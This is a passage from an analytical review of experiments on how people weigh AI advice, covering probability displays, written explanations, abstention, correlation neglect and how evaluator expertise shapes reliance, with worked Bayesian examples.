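The test cases also have to resemble the cases the system will meet in use, which is a problem for many experiments on probability advice. Cohen and colleagues chose their puzzles so that the AI was right on six out of ten. Suppose that DCNet's numbers had been perfectly calibrated on the full test set, where it was right 87.9% of the time, and that the researchers had drawn at random from its right and wrong answers to bring its accuracy down to 60%. The odds that an answer marked "90%" was right would have fallen from 9 to:

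$$9\times\frac{60/40}{87.9/12.1}\approx 1.9$$

That is a hit rate of about 65%. An honestly reported 90% would have badly misled a participant who took it at face value, so this kind of design puts probability advice at a disadvantage.

### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

Cohen and colleagues' main puzzle experiment gave 100 students ten difficult puzzles each. For each puzzle, students chose which of eight images completed a pattern, and they earned 10 shekels for each correct answer. Twenty students worked alone. The rest saw the AI's answer and were split into four groups of twenty. One group saw only the answer, and the others also saw a written explanation from a language model, a heatmap, or a probability for each of the eight options.

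The researchers measured how often students correctly overrode the AI's errors, which they call "recovery". Students with written explanations recovered from 16.2% of the errors and students with probabilities from 37.5%, or 13 and 30 of the 80 errors each group saw (twenty people, four errors each). The probability group also followed the AI's right answers less often, 75.8% of the time against 84.2%. Compared with the explanation group, it made 17 more correct decisions when the AI was wrong and 10 fewer when the AI was right, so its overall accuracy was 60.5% against 57%.

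The gap between 16.2% and 37.5% is large, but the evidence for it is weak. Neither recovery (p = .055) nor accuracy differed significantly across the four kinds of AI support. The advice also came from different systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers with explanations, DCNet supplied those with probabilities, and the researchers chose the ten puzzles separately for each condition. Claude's mistakes may just have been harder to spot. The probability display also ranked all eight options, so when DCNet was wrong, its second choice may have pointed some students to the right answer. That would be a benefit, but a different one from making people doubt the AI when it is wrong.

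According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the first version of the paper, titled "The Persuasion Paradox," claimed that fluent explanations systematically increase reliance. A revision dated 18 August reported the p-value of .055 and concluded that "no single support strategy is universally effective."

The main reason for that conclusion is an experiment in which the result went the other way. Eighty students answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with help from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six of them:

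| Advice | Followed right advice | Recovered from wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With an explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, and they were the only group more accurate than the AI, which scored 60%. (The paper gives the same test statistic, 22.30, for recovery and for accuracy, so one is presumably a copying error.) Of the experiments covered so far, this is the clearest case of written explanations helping people tell right advice from wrong.

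This fits Fok and Weld's theory that explanations help when they make the answer easier to verify. A student who is told that an argument assumes something can reread the argument to confirm it, but a verbal description of a visual pattern takes more work to check. The prompt may also have mattered, because it asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about every answer, not only the one it recommended. If students saw all of these, they could compare the case for each option. The probabilities were unlikely to help, since ChatGPT-5 often gave its wrong answers probabilities just as high as its right ones.

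In the puzzle experiment, the students did not use all the information in DCNet's probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated how often decisions would have been correct if the students had accepted DCNet's answer whenever its top probability was more than 10 points above the next one, and otherwise kept their own. This rule would have produced 69.5% correct decisions, compared with the students' actual 60.5%. The researchers set the 10-point threshold before they looked at the students' performance, but the calculation covers only ten puzzles and reuses the same twenty people's answers.

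### Combining a probability with other evidence

Suppose one in ten proposals to the foundation meets its criteria. A reviewer reads a proposal for solar-powered vaccine fridges and estimates a 40% chance that it does. The AI system also estimates 40%. What should the reviewer's estimate be now?

It is tempting to answer 40%, since both estimates agree. But each estimate is four times the base rate of 10%, so each reflects substantial evidence in the proposal's favour. If the two rest on separate evidence, that evidence adds up. Bayes' rule gives the combined odds as:

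$$\frac{\text{reviewer's odds}\times\text{AI's odds}}{\text{base-rate odds}}=\frac{\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{2}{3}}{\tfrac{1}{9}}=4$$

Odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of 80%. The division keeps the base rate, which both estimates already include, from being counted twice. This would be the right answer if, say, the reviewer was impressed by the fridge's field tests and the AI had only seen a database of the team's earlier grants.

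Now suppose that both estimates rest entirely on one letter in the application, in which a health ministry promises to buy the first hundred fridges. The AI's 40% adds no new information, so the right answer is still 40%. A reviewer who multiplies anyway counts the letter twice, arrives at 80%, and advances a proposal that is more likely than not to fail the criteria.

Most real cases fall in between. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out the correct weights for a simple model in which the person and the AI each hold a number of equally informative clues. Let λ be the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If both hold the same number of clues, the logarithm of each one's evidence should get a weight of 1/(1 + λ). In the fridge example, each estimate multiplies the base-rate odds by 6, so the combined odds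 are:

$$\frac{1}{9}\times 6^{\,2/(1+\lambda)}$$

| Share of the AI's evidence the reviewer already had | Correct combined probability |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Half | 55% |
| All | 40% |

A reviewer cannot see λ on a screen but can ask what the AI had access to that they did not. If it had access to nothing more, its agreement should barely raise their confidence. Economists call the failure to make this adjustment correlation neglect. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who treats an incorrect diagnosis as verified because the AI agrees with it.

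People don't do this arithmetic in their heads, and their intuitive version differs from Bayes' rule in other ways too. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 Americans looked at photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. They then saw an AI's verdict, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. They changed their answers most when the verdict contradicted an estimate close to 0% or 100%. Under Bayes' rule, a moderately reliable verdict should usually move extreme estimates less than moderate ones. If the AI says "over" four times as often for people over 21 as for people under 21, an "over" verdict should raise an estimate of 50% to 80%, but an estimate of 5% to only 17%.

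Half of the participants had learned the AI's overall accuracy and how often it gave each verdict for each age group. The same pattern appeared in both halves, so this information didn't teach participants how to use the AI. Publishing a system's measured accuracy is still worthwhile for other reasons.

### Radiologists and an AI that outperformed most of them

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran the most thorough experiment on experts who receive probabilities. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For each possible condition, the radiologists moved a slider to show how likely they thought it was, and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

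The researchers independently varied whether a reading came with probabilities from CheXpert, an AI model trained on about 224,000 X-rays, and whether it came with the patient's clinical history, which CheXpert never uses. They measured accuracy as agreement with the average judgment of five experienced chest radiologists, because many conditions have no definitive test and records of later care exist mainly for patients already suspected of being ill.

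CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates closer to CheXpert's but did not improve their diagnoses on average. Their diagnoses did improve when they saw the clinical history.

The average effect combines gains in some cases with losses in others. The AI's probabilities improved diagnoses when its predictions were very confident and made them worse when its predictions were uncertain. They also helped when the radiologist was uncertain and hurt when the radiologist was confident. Someone who follows Bayes' rule with correct beliefs can't lose on average from extra information, because they can always give it no weight. So the radiologists must have combined the evidence wrongly.

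Agarwal and colleagues fitted several models to explain this, and the one that fit best includes two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, which the paper calls automation neglect. They also treated the AI's reading and their own as independent, although both came from the same X-ray.

Automation neglect alone can't explain the harm. The researchers prove that someone whose only mistake is underweighting the AI still benefits from it, just less than they could. Diagnoses get worse only when people also ignore the overlap. But the two errors can partly cancel. In the fridge example, a reviewer who double-counts the letter but gives the AI's evidence half its proper weight ends up at 62% instead of 80%, which is closer to the correct 40% but still on the wrong side of 50%.

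Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data from the same 227 radiologists, with a wider set of conditions. They agreed with the benchmark 90.1% of the time without AI and 90.6% with it. Accuracy was high to begin with because most patients don't have most conditions, but a gain of half a point is still very small for an adviser that outperforms three quarters of its users. (Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more.)

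Interviewed in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Alex Moehring describes a related experiment in which fact-checkers saw an AI's probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone, and they sometimes overrode it even when it was 95% confident. Moehring attributes this mainly to overconfidence in their own information. He says the radiologists judged their own evidence about right but undervalued the AI's. Teaching people about the AI's track record might therefore help the radiologists but would miss much of the fact-checkers' problem.

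Experts may respond to AI advice differently as they gain experience with it. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned to trust good advice, or they may have stopped catching false alarms. The AI gave only flags, without probabilities.

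### How much double counting costs

Kong and colleagues' model, published in November 2026, describes when help from an AI should make a person more or less accurate. It has two settings for the person: how well they allow for the overlap, and how much weight they give the AI. For someone who ignores overlap completely, the AI can do harm if

$$\lambda > 1-\frac{\beta}{2}$$

where β is the weight on the AI's evidence and 1 means no discount. At full weight, harm becomes possible once the person already has more than half of the AI's evidence. It also requires a fairly weak AI, because a strong one contributes enough new evidence to outweigh the double counting. Lower trust makes harm less likely, so encouraging people to trust the AI fully isn't always good advice.

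But the harm in this model is small. According to the paper's accuracy formula, someone who is right 76% of the time alone, gives the AI full weight and ignores a complete overlap would fall to about 75% with the worst possible AI. Double counting mostly makes people too sure of the answer they would have given anyway. It can do more damage to decisions when the base rate is far from 50%, as with the fridges, or when people trust the AI more than themselves. It also harms any decision that depends on the probability itself, such as whether to order another scan.

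The researchers applied the model to ChatBench, a dataset in which online workers answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with help from GPT-4o or a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b. Accuracy rose from 61.2% alone to 82.4% with help, but workers with GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, while GPT-4o alone would have been right 88.4% of the time. The workers gave the AI's evidence 0.285 of its proper weight. At that weight, the advice would do harm only if the overlap were at least 86%, and the estimated overlaps were 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. The data also rule out the possibility that workers ignored the overlap completely, but can't be used to determine how much of it they allowed for.

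So undertrust was the main problem in this dataset and double counting hardly mattered, whereas the radiologists seem to have had both problems. That makes sense, because the radiologists and CheXpert looked at the same picture. Kong and colleagues measured the AI's evidence by how often the model got a question right in up to 50 attempts, but the workers never saw that number. The figure of 0.285 may therefore partly reflect ignorance of how strong the AI's evidence was, rather than undertrust.

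The researchers also simulated a rule that compared the worker's confidence with how often the AI answered the question correctly, then chose the likelier answer. The rule would have raised accuracy by 2.6 points with GPT-4o but lowered it by 1.4 points with Llama. The researchers suggest that workers did better than the rule with Llama because they could read its response and judge the reasoning, which slightly supports showing people more than a number.

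### Withholding uncertain advice

If uncertain probabilities make radiologists' decisions worse, a hospital could hide them. Agarwal and colleagues roughly agree. Based on how radiologists used the AI, they calculate that most patients should be assessed by either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, depending on the AI's prediction, and only a minority by a radiologist who can see that prediction.

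A system abstains when it withholds advice because it is unsure. How well this works depends on how reliable its stated confidence is. In the calibration table above, suppose the foundation hides every verdict with a confidence below 90%. That removes 80 verdicts, 28 of them wrong, and leaves 120, 22 of them wrong. The error rate of the advice that reviewers see falls from 25% to 18%. The system was right on 65% of the hidden cases, so a reviewer who does better than that alone on those cases is better off without the advice. With a system like ChatGPT-5 on the LSAT questions, which was often very confident in its wrong answers, abstention would remove far fewer errors.

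People may also react to the absence of advice itself. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested this with 455 people recruited online. They made eight personal finance decisions. For each, they chose an option, saw any advice the AI gave and could then switch. One group learned beforehand that the AI would advise when its input seemed beneficial. For this group, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. The other group got advice every time.

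On the last two decisions, where everyone got advice, the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option:

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two effects was statistically significant, but the fall among everyone else was not. Among the 115 self-rated experts, abstention seems to have prevented a decline in how often they accepted advice when their first answer was wrong. Acceptance fell from 56.7% early on to 41.4% later among those who always got advice, but rose slightly in the abstention group, from 60.6% to 67.2%. Measures of actual skill did not predict who responded this way.

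Wolczynski and colleagues argue that experts tire of weighing the AI's opinion against their own, and that abstention relieves them of this effort. The self-rated experts reported less mental burden when the AI sometimes abstained. But the researchers estimate that the reduced burden explains only 2.3 of the roughly 15 percentage points by which acceptance increased.

The comparison was also somewhat unfair to constant advice. On two of the middle decisions, where the other group might get no advice, the constant-advice AI recommended an alternative that was no better than the best option people already had. Such advice may be more annoying than ordinary advice, although people who encountered more of these disagreements were no less likely to accept advice later.

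More importantly, the AI abstained at random and never gave bad advice. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a system that sometimes gives no advice, but it can't show whether they would get better at rejecting its mistakes. A system that abstained when unsure would leave people without advice on the hardest cases, and the self-rated experts, who were more willing to accept the remaining advice, would also be more willing to accept its confident errors.

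## How the evaluator's expertise changes the effect

Researchers who ask whether expertise protects people from bad AI advice are often asking about different abilities, which help with different mistakes. In the abstention experiment, people counted as experts if they rated their own financial skills highly. At MIT Solve, the experts were staff and affiliates who knew the programme's standards, and at the Siemens plant they were inspectors with almost 14 years of experience.

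### Four things called expertise

Suppose the foundation's AI system wrongly rejects the proposal for well sensors, and its rationale contains several bad points. Who notices which?

| Kind of expertise | Example | What this person is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | A water engineer who has never screened a proposal | "These sensors fail in salty groundwater" is false |
| Practice at the specific task | A reviewer who has screened 1,000 proposals | "Reports no field test" is false, because applicants usually put test results in an appendix |
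| Experience with AI output | An administrator who has compared hundreds of the system's verdicts with later decisions | The system complains about replacement costs in nearly every hardware proposal |
| Accurate knowledge of one's own ability | A reviewer who knows she judges technology well and budgets badly | Her disagreement with the system means more when it concerns the technology |

The last kind doesn't expose any particular mistake, but it tells people when to back themselves. Suppose a reviewer and the AI disagree on a pass/fail decision, so exactly one of them is right. If the reviewer is right with probability *p*, the AI with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, the odds that the reviewer is the one who is right are:

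$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-q}{q}$$

When a reviewer who is right 90% of the time disagrees with an AI that is right 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is right, so she should keep her answer. For a reviewer who is right 60% of the time, the odds are 1 to 2, so he should switch. If he wrongly believes he is right 90% of the time, he will keep his answer and be wrong in two out of three disagreements. This is one reason why, in Martin's reanalysis of the chest X-ray data, radiologists whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from AI than equally accurate colleagues.

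### Three predictions

The optimistic view is that experts detect flawed reasons, because they know enough to see what is wrong with them. A second view is that experts trust their own judgment and ignore advice in any form. On a third view, experts are especially easy to persuade with a rationale that uses their own profession's vocabulary and style of argument. Each view predicts a different result when researchers add a rationale to a bare recommendation:

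| View | Following of right advice | Following of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Experts detect flawed reasons | Stays the same or rises | Falls |
| Experts ignore all advice | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Familiar reasoning persuades experts | Rises | Rises |

Experts can stay accurate when the AI is wrong either by spotting its errors or by never looking at its advice, so their accuracy alone doesn't show which they did.

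### Lay people judging moles

The most detailed comparison of experts and lay people is a study of skin disease, *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 4 August 2026). The figures below come from its 2025 preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a nevus (an ordinary mole). The AI was right on ten of the 12. Everyone got its prediction in one of four forms: with a confidence score, with a heatmap, with similar images that had the same diagnosis, or with a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

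AI advice raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the changes in percentage points:

| Form of advice | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

With only two possible answers, each of these changes is also a change in how often people followed the AI. Compared with the prediction and confidence score, the written explanation made people follow right advice 4.8 points more often and wrong advice 6.5 points more often. It therefore didn't help them tell the two apart. It raised overall accuracy because the AI was usually right, and on these figures it would do so for any AI that is right more than about 58% of the time:

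$$4.8a > 6.5(1-a) \quad\Rightarrow\quad a > 0.575$$

Someone worried about skin cancer may care more about which mistakes remain. Most of the improvement with AI came from people mistaking fewer moles for melanomas, which raised accuracy on moles by 11.1 points. Since half of the photographs showed melanomas, the overall gain of 6.1 points implies that accuracy on melanomas rose by only about 1 point.

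Xu and colleagues' own image model made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V then had to write a justification for it, whether the diagnosis was right or wrong. In one case the model mistook an atypical mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the diagnosis by pointing out that the two halves of the mole didn't match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign for melanoma, and a lay person can confirm from the photograph that the mole is lopsided. But they don't know how lopsided a harmless mole can be, so they can't judge how much the asymmetry should count.

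Lay people also seemed unable to judge the quality of the text. Three dermatologists had rated all the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right, the advantage of written explanations over heatmaps and similar images was more noticeable for the poorly rated explanations. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe (2026) reports that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

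### Physicians who had little accuracy to lose

The second experiment involved 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years in practice. They also saw 12 photographs each, but had a much harder task. For each photograph, they typed up to three possible diagnoses, in order. The conditions included eczema, Lyme disease and a rare lymphoma of the skin. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI would be right on about 79% of them.

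Wrong advice had almost no measurable effect on the physicians' accuracy, whatever form it took. Their accuracy rose most with the prediction and confidence score, by 25.8 points, and least with written explanations, by 17.7 points. This 8.1-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.268), and its confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with explanations to 4.4 points better. Zewe reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone, which matches the order of the averages, but that condition also included the confidence score, which may have helped.

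Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, lead author Orson Xu told Columbia University's biomedical informatics department that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while a less experienced person may treat it as part of the evidence.

The physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI. If they did about as well on the cases that the AI got wrong, wrong advice could have lowered their accuracy on those cases by at most 11.5 points. Each physician saw two or three such cases, which makes roughly 95 for each form of advice, and physicians would have got about 11 of those 95 right unaided.

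The scoring would also hide much over-reliance here. Suppose a physician first thinks a rash is ringworm, then switches to eczema because the AI suggests it. If the rash is really Lyme disease, both answers score zero, so the switch doesn't affect measured accuracy. In the mole experiment, by contrast, anyone who switched to wrong advice must have been right beforehand, and so lost a point. Counting how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would be more informative.

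With AI advice, the physicians' first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time. If they had always listed the AI's prediction first, they would have been right about 79% of the time. They therefore put the right diagnosis first in only about 40% of the cases where the AI had supplied it. The right diagnosis was among their three answers about 60% of the time. Many of them seem to have kept their own idea in first place and added the AI's suggestion below it.

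That looks more like under-reliance than skill at sorting good advice from bad. The physicians didn't ignore the AI, since their accuracy roughly tripled, but they gave it far less weight than it deserved on these cases. Their caution might serve them better in a real clinic, because the model's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy across the four main conditions) was only 47.8% before the researchers selected the cases.

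Written explanations may also have helped the physicians with the fourth kind of expertise, knowing when one is likely to be right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI, a significant difference. But the p-value for the higher correlation implies a sample of only about 26, so the finding needs to be replicated. Among lay people, written explanations weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong.

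### Medical students on the same task

The mole and rash experiments differed in difficulty as well as in who took part, so Xu and colleagues tested expertise more fairly by also giving the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether its advice was right or wrong.

The researchers call a participant "deferential" if they answered correctly only on cases where the AI was right. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than physicians (p = 0.037), and people who knew less about skin disease were also more likely to be deferential (p = 0.005). Columbia DBMI says resistance to bad advice scales directly with clinical experience, which is a strong claim to base on a comparison of two groups with a confidence interval of 0.4 to 13 points. The result for skin knowledge is better evidence,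 and it suggests that knowing the subject matters in addition to being a qualified doctor.

This measure of deference also picks up lack of skill. A physician who ignores the AI and is right on 11.5% of cases has about a three in four chance of getting two or three particular cases all wrong, and would then usually count as deferential. Students who know less about skin disease would count as deferential more often for the same reason. The finding that deferential participants started out less accurate is therefore hard to interpret, because the definition makes some such difference inevitable.

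Half of the participants in both experiments saw the AI's prediction before making their own decision. Among physicians with written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 points higher when the AI went first. Columbia DBMI treats this as a weak point in the physicians' protection. It may be one, but the experiment divided 153 physicians between eight conditions, or about 19 in each, so a 19-point difference amounts to three or four people. In the final round, the physicians' accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders.

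### Nurses with misleading predictions

The physicians had low unaided accuracy, so their results don't show how AI advice affects people who are good at the task. *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) examined tools that help nurses recognise patients who are about to become emergencies. According to the researchers' own account in AI Frontiers, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern for the patient from 1 to 10.

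They did this without AI, with a percentage for how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, with annotations that highlighted relevant data in the patient's vital signs, or with both. The percentage is probability advice, and the annotations are feature highlighting.

Participants separated emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better than they did without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. Performance can fall by more than 100% because the researchers measured it as the gap between the average ratings for emergencies and for other patients. For example, if participants without AI give emergencies an average rating of 7 and other patients a 4, the gap is 3 points. If they do 100% worse, the gap is zero. If they do 120% worse, it is −0.6, which means they are slightly more worried about the other patients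 than about the emergencies.

Adding annotations to the percentage made no significant difference. Annotations alone helped less than the percentage did when the AI was accurate, and did less harm when it was misleading. Highlighting the relevant data therefore didn't enable participants to catch a bad prediction, and could mislead them even with no prediction on the screen.

The algorithm performed poorly on some cases that participants handled easily without it. Its misleading advice led them away from the right answer even though they had the knowledge to reach it. This is the strongest evidence here that being able to do a task is not enough to protect people from bad advice about it.

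In AI Frontiers, the researchers write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from AI mistakes. They cite only "studies" in general for this, and their own study can't add much support. Only about 12 of its 462 participants were licensed nurses, so the researchers could easily have missed even a large protective effect of experience. For now, the result applies mainly to people with professional training and little practice.

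### Ward managers who looked less at the plan

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* involved people with much more practice at their task. Twelve of the 16 participants were ward managers or their assistants, who rated their experience of scheduling at 4.8 out of 5 on average. The other four were registered nurses. All 16 judged six suggested changes to a shift plan without explanations and six with them, in random order, while wearing eye-tracking glasses.

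The explanations were only a few words long, such as "reduction of overstaffing". The system searched for changes that would reduce a total penalty for staffing problems and broken rules. Each explanation was faithful but incomplete, since it named only the part of the penalty that the change reduced most.

Participants accepted an average of 4.44 suggestions without explanations and 4.50 with them, and their confidence barely changed. But with explanations, the median share of viewing time spent on the plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%, while the share spent on the advice rose from 18.8% to 23.7%. Average total time was about the same, at 163 seconds without explanations and 162 with them, so participants seem to have done the extra reading in time they would otherwise have spent looking at the plan.

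The researchers compare this to "placebic" explanations, which reassure people just by being there. That is plausible, but a planner who reads "reduction of overstaffing" may also know which row of the plan to check and so need less time. Eye movements don't show whether a planner checked quickly or skipped the check. The suggestions had no established right answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether explanations led people to accept worse suggestions. With 16 participants, it could also have missed a moderate change in acceptance.

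This experiment illustrates most clearly that domain expertise and experience with AI output are different things. The participants, who had years of experience planning shifts, also looked at forecasts of how many nurses each shift would need. A shaded band around the forecast line showed the prediction interval, which indicates how uncertain the forecast is. The participants scored 0.94 to 0.96 out of 1 at finding the days that needed action, but only 0.28 to 0.50 at finding the days on which the forecast was most or least certain. Many looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its widest or narrowest part, even though a note on the screen explained how to read it.

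Participants with more experience of digital tools reported more trust in the system (r = 0.28), whereas experience of scheduling had no significant relationship with trust. The researchers suggest that familiarity with similar tools determines how much people trust a system at first. The evidence for this is weak. A correlation of 0.28 among 16 people would be far from significant, so the researchers must have counted each person's five questionnaires as separate observations, even though the person's experience was the same in all five.

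### Reasons that sound like a colleague's

If familiar reasoning persuades experts, an AI that explains itself like a specialist should persuade specialists. Chanda and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built an AI that explained each classification to dermatologists by giving written reasons and marking regions of the image. Compared with AI without explanations, it significantly raised their trust in the system and their confidence in their own diagnoses. Xu and colleagues cite this study as an earlier example of explanations making no significant difference to accuracy. The persuasion view predicts higher trust and confidence without more accurate diagnoses, although trust ratings don't show how often the dermatologists followed wrong advice.

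In *Deciphering Diagnoses*, Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023) examined agreement more directly by having three experienced doctors assess diagnoses that another doctor or a model had assigned from patients' complaints. The doctors agreed significantly more often after reading a language model's explanation of the connection between the complaints and the diagnosis, even though between 5% and 30% of the model's outputs contained potential errors. The group was small, and agreeing with a good diagnosis is not a mistake, but the explanations influenced these doctors despite their experience.

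Newer evidence points the other way. Spitzer and colleagues (2026, *npj Digital Medicine*) compared several ways of presenting a language model's diagnosis to physicians. Physicians who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning did 7.2% better than those given its standard output without an explanation (p = 0.040), and 9.7% better than those given a list of alternative diagnoses (p = 0.004). The researchers tested whether the pattern held for easy and hard cases and for general and specialised radiologists, and concluded that the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

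Reasons may have helped these physicians, but not the ones who diagnosed rashes, because of where the reasons came from. For the rashes, GPT-4V had to justify another model's diagnosis, whatever the photograph showed. When a model reasons its way to its own diagnosis, the steps are more likely to contain the mistake that led to a wrong answer, such as a misread symptom, and a physician can find it there. The steps may still not reflect how the model actually reached its diagnosis, but they are more likely to be informative. Researchers could easily test this explanation by giving physicians the same diagnoses with either the model's own reasoning or a justification written afterwards.

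### Why MIT Solve's experts were no harder to persuade

At MIT Solve, the rationales raised agreement with GPT-4's subjective rejections by at least as much among experts as among students and recent graduates. This seems to conflict with the 6.7-point difference between physicians and medical students. The conflict may be partly statistical, because the MIT Solve estimates are too imprecise to rule out a similar protective effect of expertise. The two experiments also used different measures.

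The experiments also used the word "expert" for people with different strengths:

| Experiment | People counted as experts | What they knew well | What they may have lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin diagnosis | Primary care physicians | General medicine | Practice at identifying rashes from photographs |
| Nurse scheduling | Ward managers | Their wards and how to staff them | Experience of reading AI forecasts |
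| MIT Solve | Staff, reviewers and affiliates | The programme's standards | Knowledge of health care |

An MIT Solve reviewer might know exactly what the programme means by a prototype but be unable to tell whether a claim about a diagnostic test is true. If evaluators need domain knowledge to recognise a bad reason, most of the MIT Solve experts lacked the relevant expertise.

Even a health specialist would have struggled to check some of the rationales. A physician can compare an explanation with established knowledge of what eczema looks like, but nobody has comparable knowledge of which early ventures deserve a reviewer's time. The MIT Solve figures partly fit this account, since adding rationales raised experts' agreement with GPT-4's subjective rejections but not with its objective ones. However, the community screeners showed much the same contrast, so it may have more to do with the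 criteria than with expertise.

Time is another possible explanation, since expertise helps little when a screener barely has time to read both the application and the rationale. But the ward managers looked less at the plan even though they had only a few words to read for each suggestion. This suggests a longer time limit alone might not be enough, because people may not spend the extra time on the case.

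It is unclear how much incentives matter, because none of the experiments on experts varied the rewards or the consequences. The MIT Solve screeners were paid the same however well they did, and the physicians were diagnosing photographs, so their mistakes couldn't harm a patient. In the maze experiments, people checked more when accuracy paid better, so a physician with a real patient might check more carefully than these results suggest. A tired physician at the end of a shift might check less.

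A better experiment would test each person both inside and outside their field. The foundation could recruit water engineers and public health specialists, half of them experienced at screening proposals, and give everyone both water and health proposals. Some of the AI's wrong verdicts would come with a false technical claim and others with a false claim about what the proposal contains. If domain knowledge protects people from bad advice, the engineers should catch the false technical claims about wells but miss the ones about vaccines. If screening experience protects them, experienced screeners from both professions should be better at catching false claims about what a proposal contains. The researchers would also need to record each person's own probability estimate for every proposal before showing the advice. They could then find out whether the people who overrode the AI when they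 should have knew more about the subject or just had a better idea of how often they themselves were wrong.

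## Telling confidence in content from confidence produced by presentation

In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, dermatologists who saw an AI's reasons became more confident in their diagnoses but not detectably more accurate. Extra confidence is not necessarily a mistake. A reviewer may become surer that "Fail" is right because the rationale mentions a missing field test, or because it is long and well written. She might say she is 85% sure in either case, so her answer alone doesn't show why she became more confident.

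The test from Bayes' rule applies here too. A persuasive rationale justifies more confidence only if persuasive rationales are likelier to accompany right advice than wrong advice. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and a reader finds its reasons convincing in 90% of the right cases and 85% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 verdicts:

| | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
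| Convincing reasons | 720 | 170 | 81% |
| Unconvincing reasons | 80 | 30 | 73% |
| All | 800 | 200 | 80% |

A convincing rationale should therefore raise the reader's confidence only from 80% to about 81%. Suppose she instead treats a convincing rationale as three times more likely when the advice is right than when it is wrong. Her odds that the advice is right then rise from 4 to 1 to 12 to 1, or about 92% confidence. The 11 points above the justified 81% are presentation-induced confidence.

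The table also shows that a reader who starts at the correct 80% should still average 80% after reading the reasons. Her confidence should rise slightly on most verdicts and fall by more on the few with unconvincing reasons. If average confidence goes up when an experiment adds reasons, people were either too doubtful before or too confident afterwards.

Different readers find different reasons convincing. A water engineer might be convinced by 90% of the rationales for right verdicts on well sensors but only 40% of those for wrong ones. A rationale that convinces her would then justify 90% confidence in the verdict, while the same text would justify only 81% for someone who can't check its technical claims.

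### Stories that add no data

Economists have studied a related problem, in which a persuader changes someone's beliefs by reinterpreting facts that both of them already know. In the main example of Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, an investor is considering an entrepreneur's sixth startup. The first two failed and the next three succeeded. Before seeing this record, the investor considered every chance of success from 0 to 100% equally likely. If the same chance applies to all the startups, the estimate for the sixth is:

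$$\frac{3+1}{5+2}\approx 57\%$$

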